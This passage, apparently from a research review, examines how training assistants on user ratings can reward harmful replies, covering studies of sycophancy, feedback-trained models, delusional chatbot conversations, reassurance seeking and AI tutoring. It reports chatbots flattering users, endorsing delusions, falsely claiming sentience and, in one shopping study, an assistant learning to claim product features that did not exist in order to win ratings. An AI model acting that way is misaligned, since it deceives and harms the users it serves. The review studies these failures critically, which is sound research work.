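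Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used reactions from real people. They worked at Meta, whose chatbot lets users attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in 1,000 receives one. They trained a preference model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions:

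| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The trained versions were more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, which probably explains why the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, so training on approval does not always make an assistant try to prolong a conversation.

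Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They did not measure how users were doing. The preference model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

### Ratings given with hindsight

If the problem is that people rate too early, a developer could ask for ratings later. Liang and colleagues tried this with a shopping assistant. The user needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant could see which products had it. They scored the result −1 if the user bought an unsuitable product, 0 if she bought nothing, and up to 1 if she bought a suitable one, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one's.

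One assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation. Its ratings rose during training while results for buyers got worse, because it learned to claim features that products didn't have. The other assistant's ratings came after a language model had simulated the purchase and what the buyer would find out. In both cases, another model did the rating.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated their assistant twice, before and after those who bought something learned whether the product met their needs.

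| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differed, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. People who used the first assistant had an average result of −0.16, so on average they did worse than if they had bought nothing. Ratings normally leave out this comparison with no help.

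The study is good evidence for delayed ratings when a later fact settles whether the advice was right. Participants chose from prepared questions and learned within minutes whether the television had 8K resolution. The nurse has no comparable way to learn whether two months of reassurance made her more anxious. Simulating the outcome would not help much either, because the model would have to predict an effect that researchers have not yet measured. Even real hindsight may not be enough, since nearly all the women in the Melbourne debriefing trial still praised their session six months later.

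### Who knows what in therapy and in assistant use

Therapists miss declines even though they meet the same person for months. The people and systems that judge an assistant's replies often have much less information:

| | Usually available | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | One client's sessions over weeks or months | Exact starting point; what happens after the client leaves |
| Clinic using the OQ-45 | Every client's scores, session by session | The cause of a decline |
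| User | Her own feelings and daily life | How she would be without the assistant |
| Paid rater | One conversation and the replies to compare | Who the user is; what happens next |
| Assistant | The conversation so far and any saved memories | Most of the user's life |
| Company | Ratings, logs and return visits of many users | Users' state, unless it asks them |

OpenAI acknowledges part of this in its 2026 account of the Model Spec, writing that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". A company is in some ways better placed than a therapist, since it can compare millions of users and follow an account for years, but it usually lacks an outcome measure.

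The comparison with therapy has limits. A client and therapist normally agree on a problem to work on, so a questionnaire about distress measures something the client came to change. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe has made no such agreement and may not want a company to monitor her mood. Even people who want emotional support may have different aims, such as feeling less lonely tonight or leaving a marriage. Someone trying to leave a marriage may become more distressed for a while as she succeeds.

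Most requests to assistants are practical, such as fixing code or rewriting an email. An immediate rating is often a reasonable measure of help with these tasks, and a general wellbeing score would mostly record events unrelated to the assistant. The deterioration rates from therapy do not apply to assistants, because therapy clients usually start out distressed and most assistant users probably do not.

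An assistant's faults can also reach far more people than a therapist's. Saxon and colleagues could look for harmful therapists by comparing 85 of them, and a bad therapist in their sample affected at most a few hundred clients. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, so a fault that made 0.1% of them worse would have harmed 500,000 people. Because they all use much the same model, comparing users with each other does little to show whether the model is at fault. But a company can randomly give different versions to different users, which clinics can seldom do with therapists, and it can withdraw a bad version from everyone within a day.

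## Whether users approve of the answers that harm them

Training on ratings pushes an assistant towards harmful replies if people rate those replies above the alternatives. Two studies from 2026 examined whether they do. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested what happens when an assistant takes people's side in a quarrel, and a team led by Anthropic compared the content of real conversations with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

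### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often assistants endorse what users have done or plan to do. They gave 11 models general requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be the average of three rather different results:

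| Messages | Number | Rate for people | Rate for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher |
| Forum posts | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful actions | 6,560 | not given | 47% |

The human rate for forum posts is zero because the researchers picked only posts whose writers the forum had blamed. The models also had to answer these posts with only a verdict, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper, so the 51% does not come from ordinary advice. For the other messages, the rates count only replies that clearly took a side. The typical model clearly took a side in 885 of its 3,027 replies to requests for advice, though other ways of counting gave a similar pattern. The tests ran from March to August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, and newer models may behave differently.

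The models rarely told users outright that they were right. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that this was "unconventional" but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

*Science*, which published the study, later printed a critical letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026). In extracts quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that top-rated comments and expert advice may not resemble what people hear in daily life, where they flatter each other too. Meng adds that a less sycophantic assistant may seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

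In their published response, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They used strangers with no stake in the dispute as their baseline, and judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. Nobody yet knows whether close friends would side with the user as often as the models did. Meng's objection to the baseline affects the 49% figure, but not the later experiments, which compared sycophantic replies with critical ones.

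### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people and registered their analysis plans in advance. They randomly assigned participants to get either a sycophantic reply or a critical one. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being a person in one of four disputes from the forum. Forum users had blamed that person, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side.

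In the remaining experiment, 800 people each talked with an assistant for eight rounds about a conflict they recalled from their own lives. The researchers instructed one version of the assistant to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

Participants then rated how much they had been in the right. They also rated how willing they were to apologise, to do something to make things better, and to change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these ratings into one score for willingness to repair the conflict. Finally, participants rated the assistant, or the person they believed had written the reply. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies raised or lowered each average, on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

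| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live conversation (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
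| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live conversations, people whose assistant took their side were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict, and they rated its replies about 9% higher. The effect on willingness is fairly modest, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.75 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who had the sycophantic assistant would be less willing than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time. A developer who compared the two versions on quality, trust or likelihood of returning would still choose the sycophantic one, whichever of these measures they used.

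In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75% of people who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. This is somewhat better evidence than a rating because participants had to decide what to write, although nobody received the messages.

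A warm, friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. In the experiment that varied the stated source, participants who believed a person had written the reply rated it 0.64 points higher than those who believed an AI had. But the sycophantic replies changed both groups' judgements by about the same amount, so people can think less of a source and still be just as influenced by it.

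Participants also did not seem to notice the sycophancy. In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that people called the sycophantic assistant objective or fair about as often as the critical one. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect. A user could easily overlook this omission because every sentence in the reply might be reasonable.

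### What intentions after one session can show

Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the experiments are good evidence that one conversation can change what people think of a quarrel and what they say they will do about it. They also show that people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. But the researchers measured intentions within minutes of the conversation, and did not find out whether anyone apologised or how the relationships fared. At the end of the live experiment, they rightly told participants that the assistant's stance had been part of the study, so a later follow-up could not have measured how long the effect normally lasts.

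The experiments also had no neutral condition. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The 0.49-point gap could therefore mean that the sycophantic assistant made people less willing to apologise, that the critical one made them more willing, or both. It doesn't show whether either group was better or worse off than they would have been without an assistant.

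Being less willing to apologise is not always harmful, either. The forum had at least judged who was at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had done so in the live conversations, where the critical assistant had instructions to disapprove of every participant. Some of those participants may have been in the right, and persuading them to apologise would not have helped them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study with a sample chosen to match the US census. By the end of the three weeks, people who had used a sycophantic assistant were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

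When participants could choose between styles of reply, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not for the quality of its advice. The question about social interactions comes closer to measuring outcomes than anything in the one-session experiments, but it covers only one part of the user's life, and three weeks is short compared with the two months in the nurse's case.

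### Distortion in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in real conversations with Claude. They call someone "disempowered" if their beliefs about the world are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, her value judgement by pressuring her to rank jobs above nature against her own priorities, or her action by writing a public comment for her that misstates her position.

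A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what they do afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. If a user asks an assistant what to say at every step of a romance, the conversation has the potential to distort her actions, even if she likes every message the assistant writes.

They took about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one classified the remaining 110,233. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of all the conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000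 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values. The classifier found no cases of distorted value judgement. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

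These rates are rough. In a check against human labels, the larger model's rating matched exactly in 74% of 350 judgements and was within one level in 96%. But those judgements covered only 50 conversations, and the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe, so the check provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary conversations. Such false alarms matter a great deal when severe cases are this rare. If the system wrongly marked 1 ordinary conversation in 1,300 as severe, false alarms alone would produce the whole 0.076%. The system also missed some cases. In another check, the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

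The nurse's conversations would probably not have counted as distorted. The assistant's answers were accurate, and it did not replace her values or make her decisions. Sharma and colleagues would have recorded her nightly questions as reliance, which they treat as making distortion more likely, not as distortion itself. They found users like her who asked the same anxious question, slightly reworded, sometimes for 200 exchanges or more. Claude often pointed out the pattern, and many users acknowledged it and kept asking. Because the study examined each conversation separately, it could not show a habit building over many evenings.

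### Harm that users recognised and harm they didn't

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues turned to 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 in which someone had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average, and this held for all three kinds. But when distortion had apparently happened, the ratings depended on its kind:

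| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that was not their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

This is probably because some users knew something had gone wrong and others did not. People who had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude often regretted it almost immediately, sometimes because the other person was hurt or blocked them. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

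Some users who had come to believe in a conspiracy against them ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble. Yet most went on believing in the conspiracy, and some thanked Claude for helping them see it. A false belief feels true to the person who holds it, so users an assistant has misled have as much reason to press thumbs-up as users it has informed.

Ratings therefore reveal only the harm that users have recognised. A company that used thumbs-down ratings to find bad conversations would find some of the regretted messages but few of the conspiracy theories. If it also trained on thumbs-up ratings, it could reward replies that had confirmed those theories. Many therapy clients and debriefed mothers were likewise satisfied with help that had not improved their condition.

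Ratings for regretted actions are low partly because the classifier identified those cases largely by looking for regret, and a user who has just written that they regret taking the assistant's advice is unlikely to press thumbs-up. A user who acted against their own values without realising it would have expressed no regret. The results therefore show that ratings fall once users recognise a mistake, not that users dislike distorted actions more than distorted beliefs.

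The low rating for value judgements is the least certain result. When the researchers developed the classifier for these cases, they found no real examples to check it against. The classifier for false beliefs uses only the transcript, which doesn't always show whether a belief is false. For example, it may not show whether a user is right to suspect a husband of lying.

Even when users recognise that an answer harmed them, their ratings often won't reflect it. Someone who breaks up with a partner on an assistant's advice and regrets it a month later probably won't search for the old conversation to press thumbs-down.

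### Limits of the thumbs-up evidence

The ratings cannot establish that users prefer replies that distort their beliefs or actions. A user rates a single reply, while the classifier judged the whole conversation up to that point. Someone may have given a thumbs-up to a sensible reply 20 turns after the harmful one.

Users also chose whether to give a rating, and they may be more likely to rate conversations that went very well or very badly. Someone who talks to Claude about a breakup may rate more generously than a programmer whose code has just failed. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, so differences between subjects can't be the whole explanation. But people who are attached to an assistant might give a thumbs-up to almost any reply, whatever the subject.

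These users never saw a more careful reply to the same message, which they might have liked even better. Cheng and colleagues partly filled this gap by randomly assigning some people to a different assistant, and those people gave lower ratings. However, that assistant disapproved of them. A reply that showed sympathy and also asked how the other person might see the quarrel could get higher ratings.

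A conversation can have the potential for harm without harming the user. Someone who asks ten times whether to text a date, what to write and how long to wait for an answer could count as a case of moderate potential, but many such people probably got useful help and gave it an honest thumbs-up.

### Testing a preference model

If users approve of harmful replies, a preference model may come to favour them too. In a letter, Meng calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of rewards based on user preference. Sharma and colleagues checked whether a preference model of the kind used to train Claude favours disempowering replies.

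The researchers had a model write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that might lead an assistant to confirm a false belief, pass a moral judgement or make a decision for the user. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model graded whether each reply was disempowering.

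The preference model scored the replies, and the researchers looked at the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of 32 replies puts more weight on the preference model's scores than choosing the best of 2, so a bias should become more visible as the number of replies grows. Suppose 30% of the replies to a message are disempowering. If the scores are unrelated to disempowerment, the top reply will be disempowering 30% of the time, however many replies there are. If disempowering replies always score higher than the others, the top reply out of 32 will almost always be disempowering, and if they always score lower, it almost never will be.

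The real preference model behaved much like the indifferent one, in that choosing from more replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. Anthropic had trained the real model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so its scores probably reflected more than whether a reply would please the user. A preference model can also favour the worse reply to some messages and the better reply to others, with little change on average, as in the study of agreement by Shapira and colleagues.

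This weakens the claim that training on ratings *must* produce harm. Even if users give more thumbs-up to conversations with distortion, the next assistant may not learn that preference, because a company can combine or replace those ratings with other signals, such as the one OpenAI believes it weakened in GPT-4o. But the preference model did not protect users either. Training with it would probably not do much to change an assistant's existing tendency to make people's decisions for them.

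The test also covered fairly mild behaviour. In one conversation, a user who had a report due at five and had not eaten asked the assistant to just decide what to do. One reply told the user to eat, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gave nearly the same advice but added that the user knew the situation better, and asked what sounded doable. The grader counted the first, more direct reply as disempowering.

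The preference model scored the direct reply 0.84 and the other reply −0.14. If the formula for preference models applies to these scores, about 73% of raters would choose the direct reply. Many people would see nothing wrong with that choice, since the user was tired and had asked for a decision. A preference model that scores direct advice higher in such cases is not necessarily rewarding harmful answers.

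Sharma and colleagues found that the grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies that did not seem to differ. Such random errors tend to make a preference harder to detect, so a small one may exist. The 360 conversations were artificial, and the preference model came from a single company. Full training can also change an assistant far more than choosing the best of 32 replies does, so a slight bias barely visible in this test could still matter.

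Among the conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models' training may have contributed, but the rise took several months, and users also revealed more distress over the same period. As the models improved, fewer people may have complained about failed code, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Even if the new models were partly responsible, this data would not be enough to tell whether user ratings or some other part of their training had caused the change.

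## How acceptable answers can add up to harm

A series of answers can hurt a user in at least four ways even if each one looks acceptable. An assistant can confirm a belief until the user stops doubting it, or calm a worry in a way that makes it return. It can do work that the user needed to practise, and it can lead the user to see ordinary distress as illness. Clinicians and teachers saw all four problems before chatbots existed, but the evidence that assistants cause them is much stronger for some than for others.

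### Confirming a belief

A user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might keep it from being sentient. The chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". A rater who saw only that reply would probably take it for harmless, slightly gushing encouragement. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) quote the exchange in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The participants' logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages.

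In a long conversation each reply builds on the ones before it, so praise for a question can turn into praise for a theory and then for a discovery. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, based on physics that the chatbot had explained wrongly. The chatbot then flattered the user for deciding to notify space agencies. Another user began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

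The researchers read samples of the logs and defined 28 codes for the behaviors they found, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They could not read every message, so a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each one from 0 to 10 against the codes, with the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. By this method, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

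These percentages may be too high. When the researchers judged 560 messages themselves, they agreed with the model 78% of the time, but the model had already flagged half of those messages. Among the 280 picked at random, the model flagged 49, while most of the human readers found a match in only 25. The sample is small, and accuracy varied considerably between codes.

Moore and colleagues recruited people through a support group, journalists and a volunteer survey on how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The logs can therefore show what happened in such conversations, but not how common they are. The study also had no comparison group of people who had received similar flattery and stayed well.

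Many of the replies were faulty even when read individually. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or be sentient, and some replies encouraged users who talked about violence. A rater with clear instructions could have caught these faults.

Psychiatrists have long described *folie à deux*, in which one person takes up another's false belief and strengthens it. But people have also included radio and television in delusions that the technology did not necessarily cause. A chat log might therefore look much the same whether the assistant contributed to a user's delusion or the user would have become delusional anyway.

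Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using the messages of the same 19 users. In their statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will do so, and this influence fades as the speaker it affects sends more messages. They measured the strength of the influence in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

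| Whose messages | Whose later messages they influence | Initial strength | Messages until half the influence is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot | User | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User | User | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The effect of the chatbot's own endorsements faded slowly enough to accumulate. By these estimates, if a chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply, the combined influence on its next reply grows to about four times that of a single endorsement. If the user sends a delusional message every turn, the combined influence on the chatbot grows to only about 1.3 times that of a single message. A chatbot's earlier agreement therefore helps to keep it agreeing.

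The model predicted the messages much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This is some evidence that the chatbots affected people, but Mehta and colleagues point out that it isn't proof. Something outside the conversation, such as a run of sleepless nights, could have driven a user's messages and, through them, the chatbot's. An experiment could settle this, but it would be unethical to have a chatbot encourage delusions to see who develops them.

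It is also unclear what the chatbot should have said instead. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a rater who recognised one might still not know which reply would help.

### Reassurance

The assistant tells the nurse nothing false and doesn't flatter her, so removing false or flattering replies would not help her. A rater would see an accurate answer and a person who feels better.

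*A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* describes a pattern the rater would miss, in which reassurance lowers a person's anxiety and the relief makes her more likely to ask again the next time she is anxious. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, meaning that a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. It becomes a problem when the answer doesn't end her doubt, and she starts to wonder whether the reassurance was genuine and asks for more. The woman in Armstrong's case report similarly doubted ChatGPT's answers.

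The increase after each answer can be tiny. Suppose the nurse asks one question on the first night, and each night's relief raises the next night's number by 3% on average. Neither she nor a rater could notice a change that small from one night to the next, but after 60 nights she would be asking nearly six questions a night. (The 3% is invented, and a real habit would not grow so smoothly.)

In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and people with severe health anxiety described seeking reassurance in much the same way. They asked when they had unwanted thoughts, doubts or bodily sensations that they took as signs of danger. The urge was hard to resist, and asking took up a lot of their time. Some were also trying to hand over responsibility. Likewise, the nurse may want information about the dose, but she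 may also want the assistant to say the patient is safe so that she isn't the only one who has decided so.

The study distinguishes reassurance from support, which helps a person cope with a feeling instead of settling whether the danger is real. Far fewer of the people with health anxiety said they looked for support. An assistant could support the nurse by acknowledging that the evening has been hard and asking what might help her get to sleep. On any single night, though, she would probably prefer to hear that the dose was right.

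The clinical evidence for the loop is reasonable but not conclusive. For *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, Haciomeroglu (2020) surveyed 53 people with OCD and 591 others. Patients with more severe symptoms were more careful when they sought reassurance, and the more careful patients tended to be more anxious. These associations don't show whether anxiety causes reassurance seeking, results from it, or both. The eating disorders review cites a study that followed female college students over time and found that reassurance seeking predicted eating disorder symptoms. This is better evidence about which came first, but the students who sought the most reassurance may also have differed in other ways.

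The evidence is thinner for assistants. The hypothesis of Zaboski and colleagues was untested when they published it in 2026. Sharma and colleagues found repeated questions in Claude's logs, which shows that the habit occurs with assistants, but not that the answers strengthened it. A direct test would randomly assign anxious users to an assistant that answers every repeated question or to one that offers support instead after the first few. It would then compare how often the two groups still feel the need to ask a month later.

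### Doing the work for the user

When a student asks an assistant to solve an equation, a rater sees a correct solution with clear steps, but the student may have finished the exercise without practising anything. Unlike growing anxiety, this loss is easy to measure, because a teacher can test the student without the assistant.

Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, one group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had only the usual materials, such as the textbook. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that during practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor did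 127% better. When the researchers took the tools away, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the control group. The GPT Tutor group largely avoided this loss.

A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both tools helped, and that GPT Base helped a lot, even though the students using it were falling behind. The 127% gain is nearly as misleading, because the students did not keep a comparable advantage when they worked alone.

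Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Randomly chosen classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. An outside organisation tested all the students before and after, and those in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others. The plausible range is 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be anything from negligible to very large.

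The gain also rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation of a student's initial mathematical skill. By that estimate, a student one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 and one the same distance below it gained only about 0.06, so the average gain can look healthy even when the weakest students get almost nothing.

A university trial released in October 2026 seems to contradict this. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 University of Maryland instructors, who taught 2,379 students, to course websites with or without an AI tutor. Where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all courses, they were 0.29 lower, a difference that is not significant by the usual standard. Students with access also participated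 much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

The tutor is unlikely to have done the students' thinking for them, because few of them used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those used it for just one session. If it had affected only its users, each would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to send an average student to the bottom 1% of the class.

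Something else must explain most of the difference. Instructors who had the tutor may have taught or answered questions differently, and with about 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders in one group could change the result considerably. The trial is a reason to be careful about adding such tools to courses, but it is weak evidence that AI answers erode skill.

| Trial | What the tool mostly gave | How much students used it | Result |
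|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | Answers on request | In practice sessions | 48% better in practice, 17% worse afterwards |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | Hints | In practice sessions | 127% better in practice, little loss afterwards |
| Maryland | Direct answers | About 15% tried it | Grades 0.37 standard deviations lower |
| Sierra Leone | Guiding questions | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | Test scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |

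One difference is whether the tool gave answers or made students find them. In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and 2% gave direct solutions. In Maryland, only two instructors finished the term with the tutor in the mode that guides students, and 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. The Turkish trial is the best evidence that this difference explains the results, because it compared two tools under the same conditions. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in its use of teachers' input as well as in its hints.

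Teachers may matter as much as the tool. In Sierra Leone, they planned each lesson, had students work in pairs and then led a class discussion, and Google calls their role essential. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Liu, in which Arizona teachers chose the problems that 6,000 middle school students practised with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used the tutor less. Nobody assigned the students at random, so those who used it more may simply have been more motivated.

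*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students whose instructors built AI tools for their own classes. Some tools withheld final answers, but students in 25 of the 55 classes could get explanations on demand. Direct help can therefore be part of a course where AI improves learning, at least when the instructor has decided what the help is for.

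Losing a skill is harmful only if the person needs it. Someone who asks an assistant to translate a letter from the tax office may not want to learn the language, and hints would help them less than a translation. But a student preparing for an exam needs to be able to work alone. The two may send almost identical requests, and a rater who sees a single message often can't tell which one wrote it.

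### Labels and interpretations

An assistant can also change how people understand themselves. Suppose the nurse mentions that she rechecks her charts, and the assistant replies that this can be a feature of OCD and suggests speaking to a professional. That is sensible advice. But over the next month she asks about a quarrel with her sister, a missed deadline and a bad mood, and each time the assistant mentions how OCD might contribute. She may come to see all three as symptoms, although most people have quarrels and bad moods.

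*Iatrogenic Symptoms in Psychotherapy* (Boisvert and Faust, 2002) describes how therapists can harm clients in this way. A client arrives distressed and inclined to believe someone who seems to know more about her than she does. The therapist explains her behaviour in terms of a disorder, and she begins to explain it that way herself. As her idea of what is normal narrows, more of her experience seems to confirm the diagnosis. She may feel ashamed and avoid friends who could have helped, or start to feel that only the therapist understands her.

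Everyday metaphors can have the same effect. Telling a client that she is "carrying a lot of baggage" may help her make sense of her troubles, or it may convince her that she is permanently weighed down. Boisvert and Faust don't object to diagnosis itself. A sound diagnosis can explain a person's suffering and lead to effective treatment.

Two findings bear on ratings. In one study, people read a personality profile of adult children of alcoholics. Both those with alcoholic parents and those without found that it described them well. A user who reads that her habits fit a disorder may likewise be impressed by the match and give the reply a thumbs-up, whether or not she has the disorder. In the other study, therapists filled in a personality test as they thought their clients would. The results looked far more disturbed than those of real patients, so expert raters may also fail to notice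 when a reply exaggerates a problem.

The evidence that labels make therapy clients worse is fairly weak. Boisvert and Faust cite research linking psychiatric labels to poorer self-image and social rejection, but they call some of their argument speculative and ask for formal studies. *Therapeutic discourse, co-construction, interpellation, role-induction* makes a similar case from a close reading of one published series of therapy sessions, which can illustrate the process but not show how often it happens. Similar harm from assistants is plausible, particularly where an assistant saves a label in its memory and uses it to interpret later conversations, but the therapy literature cannot establish it.

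Boisvert and Faust suggest that before calling a behaviour a symptom, therapists should also look for an ordinary explanation. An angry outburst, for example, may come from intolerable stress rather than a disorder of impulse control. An assistant could follow the same rule, and a rater could check whether a single reply follows it. But that check would not reveal that the user had already read about OCD in 30 different replies.

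### Faults in a reply and faults in a sequence

A researcher could locate the harm by showing one reply from a damaging conversation to an expert who knows the relevant facts but hasn't seen the earlier messages. If the expert sees that the reply overstates an idea's merits, the reply itself is at least slightly harmful. The harm comes only from the sequence if the expert would have written the same thing. Much of the flattery in the logs of delusional conversations would fail this check, but the nurse's reassurance would pass.

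Developers can detect a slight fault by testing many individual replies. Suppose experts compare an assistant's replies with strictly honest versions and prefer the honest ones only 52% of the time. With about 5,000 comparisons, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The replies should come from both the beginning and the middle of long conversations, because the results of Mehta and colleagues suggest that a chatbot is more likely to agree with a user if it has already done so.

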